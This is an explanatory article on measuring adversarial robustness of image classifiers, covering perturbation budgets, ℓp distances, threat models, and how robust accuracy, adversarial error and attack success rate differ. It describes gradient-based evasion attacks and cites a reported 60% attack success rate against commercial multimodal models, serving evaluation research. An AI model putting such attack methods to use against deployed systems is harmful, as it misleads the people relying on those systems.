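# Success rate and adversarial error as robustness metrics: what accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget does and does not show

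## Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, and especially image classifiers. Researchers usually set a limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, on how much an attacker may change an image. They then run attacks within that limit and report either the percentage of images that the classifier still labels correctly (robust accuracy) or the percentage of attempts that succeed (attack success rate). How far such a percentage holds for attacks that nobody has run yet is harder to determine and depends on how those attacks differ from the ones already run.

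### A panda and a gibbon

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint pattern computed from the network. The picture still looked like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

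*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. An ordinary blurred photograph that a classifier happens to get wrong does not count. The US standards agency NIST classes the making of such inputs as an evasion attack, which targets a finished model through its inputs rather than tampering with its training data. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces evasion of spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks.

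Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can have a large effect by considering a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A larger image has more values, so the total shifts further even though each value still changes by only ε. With ε = 0.03 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 0.9 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) and about 45 for one of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same attack to work. They made their pattern for the panda in the same way, using the gradient in place of the weights. For each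 pixel value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase would make the network's answer better or worse.

### Measuring the size of a change

To set a limit on changes, one needs a way to measure them. Four distances are in common use, all from the family that mathematicians write as ℓp. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a change δ with components δ₁ to δₙ:

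‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

A toy image with four grey pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), illustrates the formula. Suppose an attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.3, darkens the second by 0.4 and leaves the other two alone.

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2. (It is a special case, since the formula does not work for p = 0.)
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, here 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
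- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, here 0.4.

Suppose the attacker instead brightens all four pixels by 0.2. The ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances become 4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. This change is larger than the previous one by ℓ0 and ℓ1 but smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so "a small change" is meaningful only when the distance is specified. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which of the distances they use is best, because they consider none a perfect measure of how similar two images look to a person.

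The most common distance is ℓ∞, and the budget most often used with it is ε = 8/255. The denominator comes from 8-bit images, which store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the original scale. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image.

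Papers state ε on different scales. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same budget as ε = 8 because they count in 8-bit steps. The panda example used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is about 0.004.

A limit of 8 steps is small, but the change is sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared images attacked at this budget with their originals and found that, on one standard measure of perceptual difference, the attack changed them about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing. A person looking closely could see the change in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), which presents a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures,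 warns more generally that an ℓ∞ bound alone does not quantify how distorted an image is.

A perturbation that stays within a budget in one distance can exceed a budget in another. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of such an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

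### What the attacker may do and know

The distance and the budget are part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide these into goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also argue that without a threat model, a defence's claim is either impossible to test or trivial to refute. It is trivial to refute if the attacker has no limits, because the attacker can then replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

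An attack is untargeted if it aims for any wrong label and targeted if it aims for a particular one. In malware detection, the attacker wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse.

The perturbation budget ε limits the attacker's capabilities by requiring that the distance between an input x and its altered version x′ be at most ε. This rule rests on the assumption that such a small change leaves the true label the same, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. The rule suits photographs better than some other inputs. A malware author, for example, has no need to limit how many bytes of a program change, as long as it still runs and does its damage.

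Most evaluations give the attacker white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model, including its internal weights. The panda attack needed this because nobody can compute a gradient exactly without the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the answers. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have full access to a company's model, but there are two reasons to assume it. First, security engineers have long held that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret, which is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Second, a model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, under the same limits on changes, whereas a model that withstands attackers with limited knowledge may not withstand those with more.

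### An attack is a search

Once the threat model is set, a given image either has an adversarial example, meaning a permitted change that makes the classifier err, or it does not. Finding out which is hard. At 8/255 each colour value can take 17 whole-number settings, so a CIFAR-10 image with no values close to black or white has 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits and far too many to try. There is probably no general shortcut either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even for a single-layer network, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

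What attackers do instead is climb. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, an attack tries to solve

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ,

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attack starts somewhere within the budget and takes steps that increase the loss, in the hope of reaching a point where the label flips. Such a climb can stall on a low hill while a higher one stands elsewhere.

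If an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the altered image. If it finds none, there may still be one that it missed. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change causes a misclassification, which is possible for some models but often gives a figure far below the model's actual robustness.

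### Who reports accuracy at a fixed budget

Three groups of people rely on these numbers, and they want different things from them.

Researchers use success rates to show how strong their attacks are. If two attacks face the same model under the same perturbation limit, the one that fools it more often is better at finding adversarial examples. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) calls comparison at equal ε the conventional protocol, though it proposes adding another. *SDM* (2026), a typical example, compares a new attack with established ones at six ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 24/255 and reports success rates 1.37% and 0.80% higher than those of two rivals. The practice has also spread from small classifiers to current commercial models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026)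 reports an average success rate of 60% against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at a default budget of 16/255.

Researchers who propose defences use the same kind of test to show resistance. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples and reported that it correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% under the most damaging attack they ran with full access to the model at ε = 8. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), reporting clean and robust accuracy together has since become a standard way to compare models. Recent defence papers such as *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still report both, but test against more attacks.

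Leaderboards rank models by their accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, which requires testing them all the same way. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at the same reference budget. The benchmark's stated aim is to separate real progress from defences that only appear robust. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool and RobustBench as the reference benchmark. RobustBench's maintainers also invite outsiders to try attacks built for a particular model, and if one lowers the accuracy further, they publish the lower figure beside the standard one.

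### Three meanings of "stronger"

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a published robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Readers usually want to know whether that figure will hold under stronger attacks, but "stronger" can mean three different things.

A later attack may search better within the same budget. It still changes no colour value by more than 8 steps, but it finds adversarial examples for images on which earlier attacks failed, and measured accuracy drops from 60% to, say, 45%. The classifier has not changed and those adversarial examples already existed at the first test, so the 60% was an overestimate. More iterations, more starting points or a better objective to maximise can all have this effect, as can an adaptive attack, which is designed around the particular defence.

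A later attack may have a larger budget, say 16/255. Even if the 60% at 8/255 was exactly right, it may be a poor guide to robust accuracy at 16/255. Every change the attacker could make at 8/255 is still available at the larger budget, so robust accuracy there cannot be above 60%, but it could be 55% or 5%. A better search at 8/255 would not show how steeply accuracy falls as the budget grows.

A later attack may also change the input in a way that the budget does not cover. If a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, any pixel that goes from black to white changes by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the budget, yet a person would hardly notice the shift. The same goes for a small rotation or a sticker on a road sign. The 60% figure does not cover shifted images, so it logically sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy for them. Only experiments could establish a connection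 between the two. Croce and colleagues accordingly call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient.

The distinction also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5. Defeating it with small ℓ∞ changes outside that limit does not refute the claim, though the result is still useful and may show that the defence is of little use in practice.

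Published comparisons can mix these meanings. If the classifier above has 60% accuracy under an old attack at 8/255 and 30% under a new attack at 16/255, part of the drop may come from better search and part from the larger budget. Running both attacks at both budgets would help separate the two effects.

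## Calculating robust accuracy, adversarial error and attack success rate

All three figures come from three counts. Suppose an evaluator has N test images, the classifier labels M of them correctly before any attack, and R of them stay correct under every permitted change. Then

robust accuracy = R / N

adversarial error = (N − R) / N

attack success rate = (M − R) / M

"Every permitted change" includes no change at all, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong never counts towards R. Robust accuracy and adversarial error add up to 1 and carry the same information. Attack success rate has a different denominator, and converting it to robust accuracy requires the clean accuracy, M / N:

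attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

Since R is usually impossible to compute, evaluators instead use the number of images that stay correct under a particular attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines the measured figures this way, with N as the denominator for accuracy under attack and M as the denominator for the success rate of an untargeted attack.

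Papers differ in which denominator they use. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks the audio input of models that answer questions from sound, images and text. It also divides by M, so that a model's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the attack's score. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) divides by N and counts every wrong answer, which makes its untargeted success rate the same as adversarial error. A model that mislabels 10% of clean images then has a "success rate" of 10% without any attack. Dong and colleagues switch to N for targeted attacks, where they count the images that receive the attacker's chosen label.

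Success rates from two papers are comparable only if the threat models match as well as the denominators. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 black-box attacks with different threat models. Some use the model's scores for every class, while others use only its final label. Some limit the size of the change in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, while others recolour the image or paste a patch onto it.

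### Natural error and boundary error

An image can count towards adversarial error for two reasons, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate:

adversarial error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error, (N − M) / N, is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error, (M − R) / N, is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. No image belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up to (N − R) / N. Attack success rate is boundary error divided by clean accuracy.

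Reducing one part of adversarial error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its adversarial error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that labels every point positive has no boundary, so its adversarial error equals its natural error of 50%, which makes it the better classifier by this measure.

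That verdict looks odd because the example violates the budget's assumption that a permitted change preserves the true label. An attacker who moves a point into the next strip changes its true label, so the accurate classifier is right to change its answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions by what they compare the classifier's new answer with: its old answer, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the altered input. Benchmarks measure adversarial error against the original input's label. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the altered input's label, which gives the accurate classifier in the strip example an adversarial error of zero. For photographs, though, an evaluator would need people to relabel the altered images, and at small budgets the two labels should nearly always agree.

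A different metric, the changed-prediction rate, counts a failure whenever a perturbation changes the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) compares it with adversarial error. At a budget of zero, adversarial error equals ordinary error, while the changed-prediction rate is zero. At larger budgets, the two differ by the images that the classifier gets wrong and that no permitted perturbation moves to another label. If it labels a cat "dog" and no permitted perturbation changes that label, the image adds to adversarial error but not to the changed-prediction rate. The changed-prediction rate therefore never exceeds adversarial error, and it can be much lower. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes a prediction, yet its adversarial error on ten equally common classes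 is 90%.

Diochnos and colleagues found a large gap between the number of changes needed to alter a model's answer and the number needed to make it wrong, in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs are random strings of bits, and a rule answers "yes" if every bit on its list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 3 bits and the learned rule lists 40. About 20 of those 40 bits will be 0 in a typical string, so an attacker must flip about 20 on average to change the learned rule's answer. Making the learned rule wrong takes only about 1.5 flips on average and never more than four. About half of the true rule's 3 bits are already 1, and setting the rest to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", while the learned rule almost always still answers "no". Counting changed predictions would therefore make this learned rule look about 13 times as robust as it is.

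### The direction of the error

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the tested images. Measured adversarial error and attack success rate are lower bounds.

Ordinary test error on a random sample of images is as likely to be too high as too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that measured adversarial risk, their term for the average loss under attack, is instead biased downwards. They call the gap between the true risk and the risk that a given attack finds the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Testing ten times as many images does not narrow this gap, but a better attack does, and the additional errors it finds show the minimum size of the original gap.

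### Combining several attacks

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and how they combine the results affects the lower bound on adversarial error. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an invented table in which a model has error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The average, 38%, is the error rate to expect if an attacker chose among the three at random. A real attacker would use the most effective one, so the model's adversarial error is at least 99%.

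Taking the worst attack for the whole test set can still understate the error. Goodfellow's smallest example has two images and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 fools the model | Attack 2 fools the model | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Image 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, each measures 50% error, but an attacker who tries both on every image always succeeds. With 100 images and 100 attacks that each fool the model on a different image, each attack alone would show 1% error and the combination 100%. The evaluator should therefore check whether any attack succeeded on each image before calculating the percentage. Goodfellow calls this attack bundling. Restarting one attack from several random points and keeping the best result for each image is the same procedure.

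AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, counts an image towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on about 50 published models. One was a CIFAR-10 classifier that Wang and Zhang published in 2019. Run separately, the four attacks left it with accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77%, an average of 48.8%. Combined image by image, they left 26.93%, so on more than 2% of the test images the best single attack failed where another succeeded.

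Gains of this size were rare. For 20 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, combining the attacks lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point compared with the best single attack. Evaluators usually run several attacks because nobody knows beforehand which one will work on a new model. Carlini and colleagues add that combined figures settle the comparison when each of two defences does better against a different attack.

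Combining attacks assumes that the attacker can try them all before committing to one input. Goodfellow lists cases where this assumption fails, such as when a service bans an account that keeps probing it or the attacker has too little time. Some defences also add randomness, so an altered image that fooled the model once may not fool it again. The evaluator can then choose the version that works best on average over repeated runs.

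### Two models that swap places

Because of their different denominators, robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack on two classifiers with the same 1,000 images:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 800 |
| Correct after the attack | 540 | 520 |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 52% |
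| Adversarial error | 46% | 48% |
| – natural error | 10% | 20% |
| – boundary error found by the attack | 36% | 28% |
| Attack success rate | 360/900 = 40% | 280/800 = 35% |

Model A classifies more images correctly under attack, but the attack has a higher success rate against it. The 200 images that B misclassified before the attack lower B's robust accuracy but are excluded from the attack's success rate against B.

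A model can have a worse attack success rate only because it classifies more clean images correctly. Suppose A is right on all 800 images that B gets right, plus 100 harder ones. The attack leaves 520 of the shared 800 correct for both models, so they are equally robust on those images, and it leaves 20 of A's extra 100 correct. A is at least as good as B on every group of images, yet the attack success rate is 40% for A and 35% for B. If A had misclassified the extra 100 from the start, its rate would also be 35%.

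Croce and Hein's results include two models whose order reverses when they are ranked by attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. A model from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, while one from Pang and colleagues had 80.89% and 43.48%. The first model had slightly higher robust accuracy, but the second had the lower attack success rate, at 46.2% compared with 49.5%.

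Robust accuracy is the more useful figure for choosing a classifier to deploy, because it measures the share of inputs the classifier gets right under attack. The success rate is better for studying how much damage an attack does to correct predictions, but it is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a success rate of 0%, the best possible, because the attack cannot change any of its few correct answers.

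### Success rates without the original images

Researchers sometimes have only the altered images and cannot check which originals a model got right. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, faced this problem for some of their tests. They approximated the success rate from two accuracies, one on a similar set of clean images and one on the altered images:

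approximate success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images) / clean accuracy

To check the formula, they applied it to 36 models and 19 attacks for which they did have the originals. Over the 684 combinations, the formula understated the true success rate by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points.

The shortfall comes from images that the model gets wrong before the attack but right, by chance, after it. Suppose the attack on model A turns 360 of its 900 correct answers into mistakes and 20 of its 100 mistakes into correct answers. Accuracy on the altered images is then 56%, and the formula gives 37.8% instead of 40%. Such images also inflate robust accuracy unless the evaluator counts only images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack.

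Zimmerli and colleagues found that the approximation still ranked models consistently, which was enough for their comparison. The 3.09-point figure may not carry over to other attacks. Their attacks included random perturbations, geometric masks laid over the image and common corruptions, none of which uses the model's gradients to push it away from the right answer. An attack that does should correct fewer wrong predictions by chance.

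### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Model A's lead of 54% to 52% may also be chance. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n images is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which for p = 0.54 and n = 1,000 is about ±3.1 points. If the evaluator had tested each model on its own sample, the margin on the difference between them would be about ±4.4 points, more than twice the observed lead. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the margin for a single figure shrinks to about ±1 point, which still exceeds the 0.56 points between the models from Mądry and Pang.

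Since both models were tested on the same images, their results can be compared image by image. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method, uses only the images on which one model succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't help show which model is more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it to compare models on the same 1,445 prompts, because it detects differences that comparing two separate percentages would miss.

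The totals of 540 and 520 do not show how often A and B disagree. Suppose only A stays correct on 30 images and only B on 10. Equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in 1,000 trials, so A's lead is probably real. If the counts were instead 200 and 180, equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the same two-point lead would be weak evidence that A is more robust. Publishing the result for each image, and not only the totals, lets others make this check.

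Results on different subsets of a test set are harder to compare. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) found that the ordinary accuracy of its CIFAR-10 models was about two points lower on a subset of 200 images than on 500 images or all 10,000. The gap appeared across models because the 200 images happened to be harder. Two papers that use different subsets could therefore report accuracies that far apart for the same model.

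The margin of error also doesn't account for how results would vary if the model were trained again. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed used in training. All ten reached about 99.4% ordinary accuracy. They then tried to prove, for 100 images per network, that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.007 would alter the network's answer. They succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

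That spread is probably unusual. Le and Cao did not train the networks to resist attacks, and they looked at budgets where the share of successful proofs was falling steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. On photographs of Mars's surface, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. These figures also come from certification rather than attacks. Still, showing that one training method gives more robust models than another takes several training runs, which aren't needed for a claim about one finished model. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

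### One number for the attack and the defence

Researchers use attack success rate to judge both attacks and defences, so a low rate may mean a good defence or a poor attack. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about high robustness scores.

The Wang and Zhang classifier shows how far this can mislead. One of AutoAttack's four attacks tries to increase cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Under that attack alone, the Wang and Zhang classifier kept an accuracy of 69.62%, while a classifier from Carmon and colleagues kept 61.74%. The success rates were 25% and 31%, so the Wang and Zhang classifier looked more robust. Under all four attacks together, its accuracy fell to 26.93% and the Carmon classifier's fell to 59.53%, with success rates of 71% and 34%. The cross-entropy attack had found only about a third of the vulnerable images for the Wang and Zhang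 classifier, but nearly all of them for the Carmon classifier.

Comparing attacks is therefore safer than comparing defences, because a higher success rate on the same model and images, under the same threat model, means that an attack found more adversarial examples. When two defences face the same attack, a lower success rate against one may only mean that the attack is poorly suited to that defence. The comparison is fair only if the attack would find adversarial examples in each model if they existed, and using the same attack on both does not guarantee this. An evaluator has to check it separately, for instance by confirming that the attack succeeds more often when the budget grows.

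## Choosing the budget and justifying it

All the figures in the previous section depend on ε, yet researchers rarely explain how they chose it. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert note in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) that standard budgets have emerged for many data sets, but they know of no reasons given for these choices.

### Where the usual values come from

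One early limit did rest on an experiment with people. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an attack on MNIST that changes a small share of an image's pixels. In the experiment, 349 people looked at altered digits online and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They still recognised the vast majority. The attack succeeded on about 97% of the digits while changing at most 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784).

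The ℓ∞ budgets are less well justified. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the permitted changes to reflect how similar two images look, and adopted the ℓ∞ limit because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice. They left better measures of similarity to future research.

The value of 0.3 is also about the largest budget at which their training method works. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST model at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that training failed above 0.3. No method could succeed at 0.5 or above, because an attacker can then turn every image the same uniform grey.

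Researchers who prove robustness rather than test it with attacks have often used smaller budgets. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) guaranteed an adversarial error of at most 5.8% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, lowered that bound to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the best proven bound at ε = 2/255 from 80% to 36.4%. Because the bounds were that high even at 2/255, researchers probably chose small budgets based more on what they could prove than on what people can see.

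In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues later fixed the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, values they took from the literature. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still calls 8/255 in ℓ∞ the most common case for CIFAR.

Most papers also test few budgets. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a few, and five for many. Three of those last five analysed randomized smoothing, a defence that provides a proven safe distance for each image and so gives results at many budgets almost automatically.

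### Keeping the true label

The only reason Croce and colleagues give is that the true label should stay the same for every permitted change. Otherwise the benchmark counts some correct answers as errors, as in the strip example.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to an image x that changes its true label. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a classifier can be robust only by keeping the old label on an image whose true label has changed. If the budget is smaller, a robust classifier may still fail on larger changes that don't affect the true label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large ones that keep the label.

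A budget can be both too large and too small for the same image, because pixel distances do not match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch visible. A budget that permits all noise of that size therefore also permits the pineapple, while a smaller budget excludes some harmless noise.

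A distance that always placed an image closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class would avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### How far apart the classes are

The distance between images of different classes in a data set puts an upper limit on ε. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are a distance d apart. With a budget of d/2, an attacker can move either image to the point halfway between them. The classifier gives that point a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two images. With a budget of d, the attacker can turn the cat image into the dog image.

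Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, using about 10,000 images from each of these data sets and a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data set | Budgets in use | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 to 8/255 (0.008 to 0.031) | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 (0.016) | 0.07 | 0.035 |

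A budget of 0.3 is possible for MNIST but far too large for the traffic signs, where even 8/255 would be close to the limit. According to Risse and colleagues, accuracy and robustness must start to conflict when the budget reaches the full distance, but by the halfway argument, perfect robust accuracy is already impossible at half that distance.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) made the same comparison for four image data sets and found that, at the usual budgets, the classes in all of them were more than 2ε apart, except for a few very noisy examples. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy on those images therefore exists in principle, and overlap between classes cannot explain why real classifiers score much lower.

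However, class distance poorly predicts the best training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that CIFAR-10 models reached their best overall accuracy when trained with less than a fifth of the budget based on class distance. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the best budget was about twice the one based on class distance.

A larger weakness is that these distances cover only images in the data set, and an attacker can make new ones. Tramèr and colleagues took MNIST digits, found the nearest image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for altering the digit within the budget. They asked people to label the result and counted a success when at least 70% agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, this method changed the labels of 21% of the digits, and alterations made by hand changed 26%. At ε =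 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

Both budgets are below the 0.44 in the table, but they can still change a label because people recognise a digit by its strokes, even faint ones. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background, so the two look almost equally bright.

The results also show that a high robustness score can hide errors. One model had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, which means that on 87% of test images its answer was correct and provably would not change under any permitted alteration. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the original label even for digits that people now read differently.

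### A region that follows the data

Kim, Parviainen and Malde, in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, propose keeping ε but also requiring each perturbed image to stay inside the original image's Voronoi cell. The cell contains every point that is closer to that image than to any other image in the data set. Voronoi-epsilon accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under all changes that stay within both limits.

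In their toy example, a point of class A lies at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1). With an ordinary budget of 1, an attacker can move either point onto the other, so a classifier that labels both correctly has a robust accuracy of zero on them. With the Voronoi rule, the attacker must stop before the halfway line at x = 1.5, but can still move the full distance in directions where no other point is near. If the budget is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy.

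The rule lets ε grow without forcing a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but it uses pixel distance to decide the true label. Kim and colleagues prove that, with no limit on ε, the only classifier with a perfect score on the training data is the one that copies the label of the nearest training image (except at points where training images tie for nearest). That is a doubtful ideal for photographs because, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, an image can be closer to one from another class than to others of its own, even when the classes are well separated.

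The rule would also have missed the altered MNIST digits. In the set that Risse and colleagues measured, a digit changed by 0.3 is still at least 0.58 from every image of another class, so its nearest neighbour has the old label even where people see a new digit. Kim and colleagues also leave out generalisation to new images, which a test set is meant to measure.

### What people see at 8/255

A visible perturbation doesn't necessarily change an image's correct label, since a person may notice that a photograph has been altered and still recognise what it shows. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out altered face images in a three-way choice. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35% of the time at 4/255, where their accuracy was close to the one in three expected from guessing. This suggests that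 changes at 8/255 are often visible, but it doesn't show that anyone mistook one face for another.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether people still give attacked images their original labels. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack and collected the 2,629 attacked images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images, and the three people then labelled the originals. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

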